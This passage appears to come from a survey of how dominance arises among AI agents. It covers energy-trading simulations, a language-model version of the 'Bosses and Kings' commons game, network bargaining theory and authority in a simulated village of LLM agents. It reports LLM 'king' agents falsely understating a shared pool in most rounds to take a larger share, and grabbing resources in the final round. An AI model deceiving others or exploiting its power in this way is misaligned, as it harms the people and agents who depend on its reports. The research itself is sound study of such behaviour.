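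The cooperative version, in which agents maximised the group's total energy, comes close to testing what happens when agents give their excess away. Agents did donate, mostly to the two larger models, which then stayed active for averages of 19 and 10 rounds. However, one small model shut down at least once in two of the five runs, another did so in one run, and no model earned more than it spent. The surplus was therefore not enough to keep all five models active, although cooperation also changed which jobs agents chose.

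When token prices were equal, by contrast, no agent shut down. In the competitive version, the three small models earned surpluses worth 34 to 53 rounds of spending, far more than they could use in a 30-round simulation, but no other agent ran short of resources.

Halving the number of jobs did not make the small models shut down in the competitive version. Once the larger models had shut down, there were still two jobs per round for each remaining agent, so jobs were not especially scarce.

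In another experiment, agents could spend 10 units to make a job worthless. Only one model did so, four times across the competitive runs. This is weak evidence of restraint, because an agent that wants energy for itself gains little by destroying a job. However, competing agents more often recommended the same job to several others while choosing a different one for themselves. If the others followed the advice and succeeded, they had to split the reward.

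In all five runs of the basic competitive version, the same three models outlasted the other two, creating a lasting order of wealth based on differences the experimenters had built in. The order depended on the settings. When agents could not exchange recommendations, which saved energy, one of the larger models stayed active throughout four of the five runs. No agent could keep another away from the jobs, and the order did not depend on any agent yielding. Letting agents reserve a job for several rounds would give them something to defend, and would show whether the leading models used reservations to keep the others out.

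## One agent given power over a shared resource

The agents that competed for food or jobs mostly had the same rights, and those that got ahead did so through luck or ability. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, the rules give one of four language-model agents more power than the others over a shared pool of money. That agent holds its position from the first round, so the simulation can show how agents use such a position and how the others respond, but not how the position arises.

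### The experiment with people

The simulation copies a laboratory experiment. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, gave 36 groups of four people a pool of $120 each. A person could normally take up to $30, in steps of $3, but every $3 from the pool was worth only $1 to the taker. The four then shared the remainder equally. If person i took zᵢ, that person earned

zᵢ/3 + (120 − Σⱼ zⱼ)/4

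Taking a dollar from the pool earns the taker 33 cents but reduces their share of what remains by 25 cents, a net gain of about 8 cents. It also costs each of the other three people 25 cents. The groups played only once, so a purely selfish person would take as much as possible. Yet a group earned $120 if nobody took anything and only $40 if its members emptied the pool.

In nine groups, everyone chose at the same time. In eight, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what three "workers" had done, but had the same $30 limit as they did. In the other 19, a "king" chose last and could take everything that three "peasants" had left.

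Groups with a king earned significantly less than the other groups. Having a boss made no detectable difference (p = 0.71), although comparing eight groups with nine could easily miss a moderate effect. Peasants also took more than people in groups of equals, even though they chose before the king acted.

How much kings took also depended on where the shared money came from. In a paired game with the same possible payoffs, people started with private money and could pay into a common fund, which the king could take from. Kings took an average of $0.63 from the fund. The equivalent amount in the pool game, which is what they took beyond an ordinary $30 share, averaged $18.16.

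*Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012) explains this kind of difference by reciprocity. Peasants who pay into a fund have been generous to the king, while peasants who draw on a pool have left him less than he could have had. The language-model simulation uses only the pool version of the game, in which the human kings showed less restraint.

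### Twelve rounds with language models

The simulation keeps the payoff formula but lasts up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining money doubles, up to a maximum of $120, so the pool refills completely if at least $60 remains. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and stays empty.

The first three of the four conditions are the equals, boss and king versions of the human experiment. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and the announcement can be false. All four agents in a run use the same language model. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

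| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

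For the first six models, which form the main study, survival rates were on average 53.3% lower with a boss than among equals, 76.7% lower with a king and 86.7% lower with a king who made announcements. These figures average each model's relative fall, so o4-mini's drop from two surviving runs to none counts as 100%. For the five additional models, the falls were 12%, 68% and 88%.

A model's five runs are not always independent evidence, because the main experiments used a setting that makes a model's answers as predictable as possible, and some models produced the same figures in every run. With more randomness, GPT-4o succeeded under a king in four runs out of five, down from all five, and GPT-4o-mini still failed every time.

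As in the human experiment, a king did much more damage than a boss. Six of the eleven models kept the pool going in every run with a boss, but only two did so with a king.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* makes a mistake in its closer comparison with people. The human kings took an average of about $48 of the roughly $70 that the peasants had left, but the paper gives the average as $18.16, which is only the amount they took on top of $30. It therefore concludes that GPT-4o, whose kings took $17.40 in the first round, behaved most like people. In fact, Llama was the closest of the six models compared, at $60, and GPT-4o took little more than a third of the human amount.

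Even the corrected comparison is uneven, because the human kings had no later rounds to consider. Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) had people play repeatedly in *Power Asymmetry in Repeated Play of Provision and Appropriation Games*. Unequal power still reduced what groups achieved, especially when people took from a common resource. In that case, the people who moved first also earned less than the person who moved last.

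### Moving last, taking without limit and giving false reports

A boss can't take more than a worker can. Its only advantage is seeing the others' choices before making its own. Moving last isn't always the stronger position. *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas* discusses experiments modelled on small irrigation systems, where farmers near the source reach the water first.

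With GPT-5, the boss's position produced a stable inequality. The boss took about $30 a round and the workers about $9 each, which left $63, enough to refill the pool. If they did this for 11 rounds and everyone then took $30 in the last round, the boss would earn about $293 and each worker about $216. The group total would be $942, exactly the reported average.

This is the closest the study comes to a lasting dominance relation, with the boss regularly taking more and the three workers holding back. The hierarchy has only two levels, like the star network, and the experimenters chose who would be at the top. However, no rule required the workers to hold back.

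The boss and the king both move last and see the same information, but only the king can take without limit, so comparing them isolates the effect of unlimited taking. In the main study, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. With GPT-5, the pool lasted all 12 rounds under a boss but collapsed after about four under a king. The model and its goals were the same in both cases, and the limit on the boss's taking protected the pool.

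False announcements mainly affected how agents divided the money. In the main study, kings misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it so that peasants would take less. The misreporting did not detectably shorten the pool's life further, but the king's average share of what the peasants left rose from 56% to 65%, and payoffs became less equal.

The number of false reports is weak evidence of how readily these models lie unprompted, because the king's instructions allowed it to announce a false figure and the peasants were warned that the figure might be false. One GPT-4o-mini king announced $150, more than the pool could hold, and a peasant pointed this out in its reasoning.

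### What restraint is worth to a king

A self-interested king with several rounds ahead has good reason not to empty the pool. Suppose first that the peasants never take anything. A king who takes all $120 in round one earns $40, and the game is effectively over. If nobody takes anything for 12 rounds, each agent earns 12 × $30 = $360.

The king can earn even more by taking $60 a round, which leaves enough to refill the pool, and emptying the pool only in the last round. It then earns $20 + $15 = $35 in each of the first 11 rounds and $40 in the last, for a total of $425. Each peasant ends up with $165 instead of $360.

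The payoffs in the second column below apply when each peasant takes $12 a round, as GPT-4o's peasants often did, leaving $84 of a full pool.

| What the king does | Its total if peasants take nothing | Its total if peasants take $12 each |
|---|---|---|
| Empties the pool in round one | $40 | $28 |
| Never takes anything | $360 | $252 |
| Leaves $60 each round, then empties the pool in the last | $425 | $281 |

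Emptying the pool at once is short-sighted when the peasants are restrained, because leaving a dollar costs the king 8 cents now but, below the $60 mark, adds two dollars to the next pool.

One GPT-4o-mini king found $78 in the pool and took $72. In its reasoning, it compared payoffs for the current round and described the remaining $6 as "a reasonable amount" for regeneration. It earned $25.50, slightly less than the $26 it would have earned by taking everything. Taking only $18 would have earned $21 and refilled the pool, so the king gave up 11 more rounds for an extra $4.50.

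Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the problem. In separate tests, all six models in the main study chose the better long-term strategy over taking the maximum immediately in 92–96% of questions. However, the prompts in the game give a formula only for "your payoff this month". They include the remaining months and the doubling, but agents are never told to maximise their total over 12 rounds or warned that the pool collapses below $12.

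A king that considers only the current round may therefore be following the prompt literally. Researchers could test this by rerunning the simulation with a prompt that supplies the missing information and sets an explicit goal of maximising total earnings. If kings then stopped emptying the pool, the original collapses would be mostly due to the time horizon the models used rather than the weight they gave their own payoff.

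### When peasants expect the worst

Peasants sometimes took too much before the king did. In the king condition, o4-mini's peasants exceeded their fair share of the sustainable amount in every choice they made, and o3's and GPT-5's did so in about two thirds of theirs. Among equals, o4-mini agents did so 20% of the time, o3 agents 9% and GPT-5 agents 8%.

Some peasants reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they should take the maximum first. This reasoning is correct in a single round with a selfish king. One o4-mini peasant argued, by working backwards from the last round, that everyone would take the maximum in every round, but this is wrong if the king plans ahead.

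Suppose two rounds remain and the king finds $60 in the pool. Taking it all earns the king $20, while leaving it earns $15 now and refills the pool. Even if the three peasants together take $30 in the last round, the king can take the other $30 and earn another $10, for a total of $25.

A peasant can gain from leaving money for such a king. If the other two peasants have each taken $30, the third earns $10 by doing the same, because the king's best move is then to take the last $30. If the third peasant takes nothing, the king has $60 left, and the peasant earns $15 now and $10 in the last round. The peasants' fear makes sense only if they expect the king to be short-sighted.

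Peasants can also finish off a pool that the king has nearly emptied. In one Llama run, they took $15 each and the king took $60 of the remaining $75. The pool grew back to only $30. In the next round, the peasants took $9 each, and the pool collapsed.

These cases complicate the study's main correlation. Across the eleven models, the pool tended to survive for less time when leaders took a larger share of what remained (a correlation of −0.86). *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* concludes from this that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource.

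Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. A king who finds $75 and causes an immediate collapse must have taken at least 88% of it, while a king who finds $75 and keeps the pool full can take at most 20%. When peasants leave very little, even a small amount taken is a large share of what is left. Comparing the boss with the king gives stronger evidence that the leader's power matters, because the experimenters changed that power directly.

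### The last round

GPT-4o's kings sustained the pool, but not out of lasting concern for the peasants. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes one run in detail, in which the king took about $15 a round through round 11 and about $75 in round 12. Its stated reason was that sustainability no longer mattered in the final month. In the run shown for o3, the kings also took a large share only in the last round.

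Taking $75 in the last round gains the king $6.25 and costs the three peasants $56.25 between them. A patient self-interested agent would make that trade, but an agent that cared much about the group would not. The earlier rounds also fit the self-interest explanation fairly well. With $84 available, the king could take at most $24 without shrinking the next pool, so taking $15 instead cost it only 75 cents a round.

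The agents' stated reasons are harder to interpret. Human annotators classified 90% of the GPT-4o kings' explanations in this condition as prosocial, meaning concerned with the group. But a king could also give such an explanation if it were sustaining the pool only to keep earning from it. The kings' behavior in the last round is better evidence of their motives, because they have no future earnings to protect.

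Agents also take more at the end when all have equal power. In that setting, the average group total was $920 for each of Llama, Grok and Gemini, which is exactly what four agents earn if each takes $15 for 11 rounds and $30 in the last. The study rates this as fully efficient because the agents take as much as the pool can sustain, although the group would have earned $1,440 by taking nothing.

### Would an agent win this power?

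A model told it is a king might act like the kings in its training text. To test this, the experimenters replaced the role names with "Agent A" and "Agent D" and left the rules unchanged. GPT-4o-mini's pool still collapsed in all five runs, and GPT-4o's pool still survived in all five.

The GPT-4o-mini result is more informative because its kings could have become much less greedy without the title, while GPT-4o could hardly have survived more often. The test covered only two models and one condition, so names might still affect models with less extreme results, such as GPT-5 or o3.

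The models also don't learn between runs, so a king that destroys the pool in round one starts the next run with no memory of the loss. A reinforcement learner would go through many collapses and might discover that leaving $60 pays more. But learning might not restore cooperation. In *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, strategies evolve in two repeated games, and cooperation declines in both as power becomes more unequal.

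The most important limit is that the rules give the king his power. The peasants can't remove him, and they can't leave for another group as followers could in Powers and Lehmann's model. Perolat and colleagues' map experiments come closer to testing whether hierarchy emerges on its own, because agents with equal rights learned to exclude one another.

A stronger test would start with four equal agents and let them compete for the king's role, for example by bidding part of their future earnings. If each peasant takes $12 a round and the king leaves $60 in the pool until the end, the king earns $281 and a peasant $213, so the role is worth up to $68. An agent that planned to empty the pool immediately would value the role at only $24, the difference between the king's $28 and a peasant's $4. The bids would show how far ahead the agents were thinking before any of them had power.

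In another version, the agents could elect a king every three rounds, while a control group chose one by lottery. The lottery would give the same agent all four terms in only one run out of 64. If elections did so much more often, and a different agent won in different runs, the agents would have created a lasting position of power that nobody had assigned. The experimenters would still have created the role of king, so a further version could begin without one and let the agents decide whether anyone should be allowed to take more than $30.

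## Control over the routes between agents

The king in the shared-pool simulation has power because the rules let him move last and take without limit. An agent can also have power because of its position, like the farmer who controls the only bridge.

An agent positioned between two others can benefit in two ways. If both neighbours need a deal with it, it can make them compete for that deal. If they need to reach each other, it can block or tax whatever they send, which is called routing control. These advantages often occur together, but they can also favour different agents.

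### One deal per round

Most experiments on bargaining in networks follow a design that Karen Cook, Richard Emerson and colleagues published in 1983. *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of the field by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016), describes the design. Experimenters randomly assign people to positions in a network, which they keep throughout. Linked people trade offers on how to divide a fixed amount, and a pair that doesn't agree in time gets nothing. In most of these experiments, each person can close only one deal per round. Because positions are assigned at random, a consistent gap in earnings between positions must come from the network rather than the people.

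Suppose A, B and C stand in a line, and each link is worth 24 points to the pair that uses it. B can deal with only one of its neighbors, and A and C can deal only with B, so either A or C gets nothing. If A offers B 12 points, C would rather offer 13 than get nothing, and A then has a reason to offer 14. The bidding stops only when B gets all 24. The same result appears in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare for one seller facing two buyers, since both buyers want the good at any price below its full value to them.

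People don't go to that extreme in experiments. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, B typically gets about five sixths, or 20 of the 24 points, because of fairness and pride. These also affect the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide a dollar and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers tend to offer about a third, although a person who cared only about money would accept a cent.

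Bonacich (2011), in *Exchange Networks*, simulates bargaining over 24 points between agents that have no such scruples. They learn by a single, very simple rule: an agent that got no deal in one round offers more in the next, and an agent that got a deal offers less.

The rule is enough to shift the split towards B. Suppose offers and demands change by one point at a time, everyone starts at an even split, and B deals with whichever neighbour offers more, provided the offer meets its demand. In round one, B gets 12 from A. B then demands 13, A drops its offer to 11, and C, which missed out, raises its offer to 13. B gets 13 from C in round two. In round three, B demands 14 and both neighbours offer 12, so nobody deals. B then lowers its demand by a point, and A and C each raise their offers by a point. B gets 13 in round four and 14 in round five. Its take rises by about a point every three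 rounds and reaches 24 in round 35. Under the same rule, two agents who could deal only with each other would keep returning to 12 each.

This suggests another possible reason people stop at 20 points. If they also adjust gradually, the session may end before the split reaches its limit.

B's advantage depends on the limit of one deal. If B could deal with both neighbours, neither would have to outbid the other, and each pair could split its 24 points evenly. B would still earn twice as much in total as A or C, but no more than its partner in each deal. The Toronto slides list this limit among the few features of the experiments that strongly affect the results.

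The two outsiders can also act together. Neuhofer and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Cook and Mary Gillmore in which weaker participants could form a coalition against a stronger one. They often did, more readily when power was very unequal, and the coalition and the stronger participant then split the profits almost evenly. In the A-B-C line, an even split between the coalition and B would give A and C 6 points each per round, compared with an average of 2 when B takes 20 and chooses between them at random.

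### A fourth agent in the line

Adding D next to C weakens B's position. B can still threaten to leave A for C, but C can now make a deal with D instead, so B would have to offer C more than C gets from D.

The theory of balanced outcomes makes this precise. An outcome specifies who deals with whom and what each agent gets. It is stable if no two linked agents could both do better by dealing with each other instead. In the four-agent line, A deals with B and C with D, and the outcome is stable as long as B and C together get at least 24. That allows splits of 12 and 12, 8 and 16, or 6 and 18.

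To choose among these, let o be an agent's outside option, meaning the most it could get by luring another neighbour away from its current deal. Two partners x and y first receive their outside options and then share the rest equally:

vₓ = oₓ + (24 − oₓ − o_y)/2

An outcome is balanced if every pair that deals splits its points this way. A has no alternative, so its outside option is 0. B could instead deal with C by matching what C already gets, so B's outside option is 24 − v_C. The formula then gives v_B = 24 − v_C/2, and by symmetry v_C = 24 − v_B/2. Both equations hold only if B and C get 16 each, leaving 8 each for A and D. According to the Toronto slides, this is also the split that people reach more often.

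| Points for each agent | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of three | 0 | 24 | 0 | | |
| Line of four | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | |
| Line of five | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

An agent's bargaining power depends on the alternatives its partners have, as well as on how many partners it has. In the line of five, C is in the centre and has two possible partners, as B and D do. But B and D each have a neighbour at the end of the line who has no other possible partner, so neither needs C. The economist Mihai Manea makes the same point with a buyer linked to four sellers. Each seller is also linked to two other buyers who can buy from nobody else, so the well-connected buyer can't get a good price.

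Timing can make the splits more equal than those in the table. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a theory by Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt in which pairs settle one after another. If A and B settle first in the line of four, C can bargain only with D and can expect only an even split. Agents that foresee this have a reason to ask for less and settle early.

A single extra link can remove B's advantage. If A and C can also deal with each other, the line of three becomes a triangle, which has no stable outcome. Whoever is left out can always offer one of the other two a better deal, so the result depends on which pair settles just before the deadline. Over many rounds, three equally quick agents would average 8 points each.

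### Reaching the split without a planner

Kleinberg and Tardos proved that a network has a balanced outcome exactly when it has a stable one, as *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* (2009) recounts. They also gave an efficient method for calculating balanced outcomes, but it requires information about the whole network. For learning agents, it matters more whether neighbours who know only their own alternatives can reach a balanced outcome.

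Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues (2009), in *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks*, showed that agents can reach balanced outcomes by repeatedly rebalancing one pair at a time. In the line of four, suppose everyone starts with 12. When A and B rebalance, B moves to 18. C and D then rebalance, and C moves to 15. As the two pairs continue to take turns, B moves to 16.5 and then 16.1, C moves to 15.8 and then 15.9, and both soon settle near 16.

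The procedure first fixes who deals with whom. *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* objects that agents lose their bargaining power if the pairs are fixed in advance, and that the proof allows convergence time to grow exponentially with the size of the network. Bayati, Borgs and colleagues (2015), in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks*, proved that bargaining converges quickly when agents instead keep updating their offers based on estimates of their best alternatives. Their agents follow this rule mechanically and don't plan ahead.

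In the line of three, identical agents end up unequal because no other outcome is stable. In the line of four, an even split is only just stable, because B and C already have the 24 points they could get by dealing with each other. But under the rebalancing rule the agents leave the even split at once, so the inequality there depends on how they bargain as well as on their positions in the line.

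### Who can block whom

None of these agents passes anything on. To study routing control, researchers count routes instead of deals, most often with betweenness. If π(h, j) is the number of shortest routes from h to j, and πᵢ(h, j) is the number of those that pass through i, agent i's betweenness is

BCᵢ = Σ πᵢ(h, j) / π(h, j)

with the sum covering every pair of other agents that has a route.

Sims and Gilles (2016), in *Middlemen and Contestation in Directed Networks*, argue that this can greatly overstate an agent's power, because agents who are blocked on the shortest route may have another one. They define a middleman as an agent that lies on every route from some agent to another. Its brokerage, bᵢ, is the number of such pairs, counting each direction separately. To get its middleman power, they divide by the number of pairs that have a route but no direct link:

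νᵢ = bᵢ / B

The hub of a star has a middleman power of 1, the maximum, and an agent that others can always avoid has 0.

A farmer who owns the only bridge between two other farmers has a middleman power of 1. If someone builds a second bridge a day's walk upstream, the owner's middleman power drops to 0, because the other two farmers can now reach each other without the owner. But the owner's betweenness doesn't change, because the shortest route still crosses the owner's land.

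Neither figure quite describes the owner's position. If a farmer loses three sacks of grain by taking the longer route, the owner can charge almost three sacks to cross, but no more. Middleman power is all or nothing, so it misses this partial control. Flow betweenness, one of the alternatives that Abeltino and colleagues review, measures how much of the maximum possible flow between other agents passes through an agent. It takes longer routes into account, but not how much a farmer would lose by using them.

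An agent can also have middleman power without being above anyone. In a ring of six where goods travel only clockwise, each agent has a middleman power of 5/12, because goods can't get past an agent that refuses to pass them on. There is no hierarchy, because every agent can block the others and also depends on them.

Sims and Gilles applied their measure to a well-known record of who sought advice from whom among 21 managers at one firm. The most central manager was not a middleman.

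| Manager | Colleagues who asked for advice | Colleagues asked for advice | Betweenness | Middleman power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15 | 12 | 0.231 | 0 |
| 21 | 15 | 8 | 0.176 | 0.147 |
| 15 | 3 | 9 | 0.092 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 0.071 | 0.090 |

(Betweenness is on a scale from 0 to 1 here.)

Many short routes passed through manager 18, but every one of them had an alternative. Manager 15 had far fewer connections but was the only link for 34 pairs of colleagues. David Krackhardt, who collected the data, had also singled out manager 15 as important. A person can become a middleman with few contacts. Only one colleague consulted manager 8, so manager 8's advice could reach anyone else only through that colleague.

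The record shows which agents could have blocked advice, but not whether any did. A middleman could also distort what it passes on, much as the kings misreported the size of the pool. Popular agents aren't necessarily middlemen, including those that become hubs of attention among language-model agents.

The ranking of middlemen can also depend on which way information is assumed to flow. Sims and Gilles analyze a network of marriages among the leading families of fifteenth-century Florence. If information flowed only from the bride's family to the groom's, they give the Pazzi a middleman power of 0.503 and the Medici 0.269. If it flowed both ways, the Medici rank first with 0.470, though three new links would have been enough to bypass them completely.

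Middleman power also predicts bargaining outcomes poorly. In the line of five, it is 0.67 for C and 0.5 for B and D, yet C gets nothing when each agent can make only one deal. C's position would be valuable if the agents needed to send goods along the line. In a simulation, the strength of the central position depends on what the designer lets agents do through their links.

### When agents choose their own links

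So far the networks have been fixed. If agents can add and drop links, those that pay a middleman have a reason to bypass it, and others have a reason to become middlemen. Sociologists call a gap between agents with no direct contact a structural hole, and an agent that bridges one can profit.

In *Structural holes in social networks*, Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005) concluded that competition over the routes between agents ends in a star network, with a single hub connecting all the other agents. In their model, every pair of connected agents creates some value. Two agents with a direct link split it equally, while agents that deal through middlemen give those middlemen a share. Agents therefore form links to trade, to earn shares as middlemen and to avoid paying other middlemen.

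Buskens and van de Rijt reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Dynamics of Networks If Everyone Strives for Structural Holes* (2008). When all agents try to bridge gaps, the networks that usually last spread the benefits evenly, and no agent keeps an advantage. Typically, these networks have two groups of equal size, and each agent is linked to everyone in the other group and nobody in its own.

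#### What a bypass is worth

A small example shows that the cost of links matters a lot. Suppose six agents trade, and each pair creates 6 units of value per round. If the two agents are directly linked, they get 3 each. If they need a middleman, they and the middleman get 2 each. If they have a choice of routes, they pay nothing to the agents in between. Each agent pays c per round for each of its links.

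In a star, the hub earns 3 from each of its five direct trades and 2 from each of the ten trades between outsiders, for a total of 35 before link costs. An outsider earns 3 from trading with the hub and 2 from trading with each of the other four outsiders, for a total of 11. If two outsiders add a direct link, each gains 1, because they still need the hub to reach everyone else. Bypassing the hub is therefore worthwhile only if the link cost, c, is less than 1.

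Four new links, joining the five outsiders in a chain, would end the hub's power over everyone. Each outsider would gain 4 and lose c for each of its one or two new links, so all of them would benefit if c is less than 2. When c is between 1 and 2, the hub keeps its position only because the outsiders don't act together, much like the two weaker bargainers who had not formed a coalition.

A ring would be an equal alternative to the star. Every pair has two routes, so no agent can charge the others, and each earns 15 − 2c. If c is 1.5, each agent in the ring earns 12, while the hub of a star earns 27.5 and each outsider earns 9.5. No agent in the ring gains by adding or dropping a single link.

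But two agents can break the ring if they rewire it together. Suppose agents on opposite sides form a link, and each drops an old one so that the ring becomes a line with the two of them in the middle. If the two traders and all the middlemen between them split the value of each trade equally, the two agents in the middle each earn 16.9 instead of 12. Agents can't break a star this way, because outsiders who drop the hub lose more than they gain. So whether equality lasts depends partly on how many changes agents can make at once.

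#### Costs and limits

Each agent in Buskens and van de Rijt's model tries to minimise its constraint, a measure that is high when an agent has few contacts or when its contacts also know one another. Links carry no separate penalty. The hub of a six-agent star has a constraint of 0.2, while each outsider has a constraint of 1. Two outsiders can each lower their constraint to about 0.92 by linking to each other, so the star begins to break up. In the network with two groups of three, everyone has a constraint of 0.33. Dropping a link would raise an agent's constraint to 0.5, and adding one within its own group would raise it to 0.54.

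That network has nine links, compared with five in the star. It wouldn't survive in the trading example with c at 1.5, because an agent could drop one of its three links and save the cost without losing any trade. Outsiders can keep adding links that bypass a hub when links are free, but expensive links discourage this and so favour a hub.

A limit on how many links each agent can keep also matters, because a hub for six agents needs five. If no agent could keep more than two, the only connected networks would be lines and rings. At a link cost of 1.5, the two agents at the ends of a line would gain by linking to form a ring, and two agents on opposite sides of the ring would gain by turning it back into a line. Some agents would be middlemen for a while, but none could remain one.

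The model in *Strategic Network Formation with Structural Holes*, by Kleinberg and colleagues, includes cases where links between distant parts of an organisation take more effort to maintain. An agent that could maintain such links with less effort would start with an advantage as a broker. In bargaining networks with one deal per round, few arrangements seem to last. In *The Stability of Exchange Networks*, Doğan, van Assen and colleagues (2007) found very few stable networks of up to eight agents at different link costs.

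### A direct test with equal learners

The evidence on learning agents is indirect. Bonacich's agents adjust their offers by a single rule, the bargaining experiments used people, and the models of link formation are used to find networks that nobody would want to change. None of these studies tests reinforcement learners that are equal except that some control routing.

A direct test could use the trading example. Six agents with the same learning algorithm and starting wealth would trade on a star network, with one agent at the hub. In each round, the hub would set a toll for trades between the outer agents, who could either pay it and split the remaining gains or forgo the trade. Each agent's reward would be its own earnings. A comparison group would trade on a ring, where trades can be routed around any single agent. Each of the six agents should be the hub in an equal number of runs,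 so that a quirk in one agent's starting weights is not mistaken for an effect of position.

The hub should learn to charge nearly 6 if the outsiders have no alternative. People might refuse such a toll out of pride, but agents rewarded only for earnings would gain nothing by refusing unless the hub responded by learning to charge less.

The next step would be to let any two outsiders build a bypass at a cost of 1.5 each per round. A toll of 5 takes 2.5 from each of them, so a bypass would pay for itself. If the hub kept its toll just under 3, the two would have no reason to build one, and the hub would collect nearly 30 per round from the ten pairs. If the outsiders learned to build the whole chain together, the highest toll the hub could charge without being bypassed would fall to just under 1.5. A hub that learned restraint would keep its position longer, like a king who leaves $60 in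 the pool.

Learning might fail here because the hub gets the reward from a high toll immediately, while outsiders build bypasses only later. Varying how quickly outsiders can build would show how much the delay matters. Researchers could also charge for bypasses in advance and give some outsiders too little wealth to pay. If the hub then charged the poorer agents more, unequal wealth and unequal position would reinforce each other.

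The agents could start with no links and learn which ones to build, to test whether hubs arise without being assigned. Based on the models of link formation, the experiment could vary how much reward an agent gives up for each link and the maximum number of links per agent.

Finally, the experimenters could swap the hub with an outsider late in training. The new hub might earn less than the old one if the other agents had learned to accept bad terms from one particular agent, as they could in Rachum and colleagues' transplant test. The experimenters could check for this by letting the former hub bargain with each of them directly, with no route to control. If they still accepted bad terms from it, control over a route would have turned into dominance.

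## Authority and attention among language-model agents

An agent that controls no route, store or prize can still lead if others follow its suggestions. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, looked for this kind of authority in a simulated village. They asked whether the village would come to resemble the sociologist Fei Xiaotong's account of rural China, in which a person's obligations are strongest towards close relatives and weaken with social distance. They did not tell the agents about the theory.

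### Suggestions in a village of 18

The village has two families of six agents each and six agents without relatives. In each of 30 rounds, the program sorts the agents into communities, mostly by how close they feel to one another. Members make speeches and discuss how to divide the work of producing three kinds of goods. Each agent proposes a plan for itself and can suggest plans for up to three others. Each agent decides its own work, and nobody votes on the suggestions or enforces them. The main runs used the language model DeepSeek-V3, with five random seeds for each of two skill distributions.

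An agent's authority score measures how closely other agents' final choices match the plans it suggested to them. With other factors held constant, an agent that made one standard deviation more suggestions scored on average 0.82 standard deviations higher when all agents had the same skills, and 0.78 higher when they had different specialities. Neither the complexity of an agent's speeches nor its accumulated utility (how well it had satisfied its wants so far) made a significant difference. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents gain authority by setting the agenda.

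Part of this link follows from the definition, because an agent that suggests nothing to others automatically scores zero. If an agent makes K suggestions to others, and dₖ is the gap between suggestion k and what its recipient did, the published formula is

authority = 1 / ((1 + 1/K) × Σₖ dₖ²)

If an agent makes K suggestions that all miss by the same distance d, the published formula gives a score of 1/((K + 1)d²), so an agent with three suggestions scores half as much as an agent with one equally accurate suggestion. If the program used this formula, the positive link must come from differences between agents that gave advice and agents that gave none, or from greater accuracy among frequent advisers. The program may have used a different formula, because Ji and colleagues describe a score that approaches 1 for perfect matches, while the published formula has no upper limit.

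A close match also doesn't show that the suggestion changed the recipient's choice. The agents soon settled into regular specialities, so an agent could score well by advising its neighbours to keep doing what they were already doing. Researchers could check this by withholding a random half of the suggestions from their recipients. If choices matched the withheld suggestions as closely as the delivered ones, the score would be measuring how well an agent predicts its neighbours instead of its authority over them.

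How long individual agents kept their authority is also unclear. Scores remained unequal throughout the 30 rounds, but the distribution of scores doesn't show whether the same agents stayed on top. The regressions have 540 observations, which is 18 agents times 30 rounds, so they seem to cover either a single run or averages over all five runs.

### What kinship and pooling built in

After each round of work, the members of a community pool what they have produced. The program divides each good in proportion to how strongly each member wants it. Suppose the pool holds 8 sacks of grain, and member A's preference for grain is 0.6 while member B's is 0.2. A gets 6 sacks and B gets 2, so each has 10 sacks per unit of preference. A and B also get equal amounts of every other good per unit of preference. An agent's utility is its supply of whichever good is scarcest relative to its preferences,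 so A and B end up with equal utility, even if A did all the work.

Apart from leftovers from earlier rounds, all members of a community therefore get the same utility in a round. Accumulated utility can differ only when agents have belonged to different communities or worked alone. This makes accumulated utility a poor measure of individual success, so its weak link with authority is unsurprising. Equal utility within a community also means that a leader cannot use its authority to get more than its followers.

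The set-up also favoured cooperation within families. Relatives started out feeling closer to one another, and Ji and colleagues list a "kinship protection floor" among the conditions they fixed in advance. Agents can make suggestions only within their community, and closeness affects which agents share one. The program forms communities by dividing up a network of links between agents. Two agents that rate each other 5 on the five-point closeness scale have an average chance of 55% of a direct link, compared with 15% for two that rate each other 1. These rules made it likely that few suggestions would go from one family to the other. The actual share was 6.9%, compared with about 24% if agents had chosen recipients at random from the whole village.

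The prompts also directed attention to status by having agents rate one another's actions after each round for the respect they showed and for attempts to command or submit. When Ji and colleagues removed the modules for emotion, ethics and social identity, average authority fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3. The share of proposals addressed to others fell from 44% to 14%, a similar proportional drop, so the agents may have lost authority mainly because they gave less advice. That explanation fits Gemini-2.5-flash-lite less well, because authority fell by 39% but the number of proposals fell by only 13%.

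### What starting skills changed

In the equal-skill version, every agent began with 2 points of skill in each kind of work. In the specialised version, agents had 4 points in one kind and 1 in each of the others, and each of the three groups had its own speciality.

| | Equal skills | Specialised skills |
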